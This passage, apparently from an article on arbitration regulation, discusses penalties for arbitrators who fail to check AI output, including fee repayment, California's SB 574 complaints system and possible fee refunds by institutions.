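Other penalties could make arbitrators more careful without exposing them to lawsuits. An English court that removes an arbitrator can order the repayment of fees. SB 574 also expands the complaints system in California's voluntary certification programme for arbitration providers, and the State Bar may publish the name of a certified provider that breaks the ethical standards. Institutions could also refund the parties' fees whenever a court sets aside an award because the arbitrator failed to check AI output. The refund would not cover the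 parties' legal costs, but it would shift some of the loss to the people who could have prevented the mistake.
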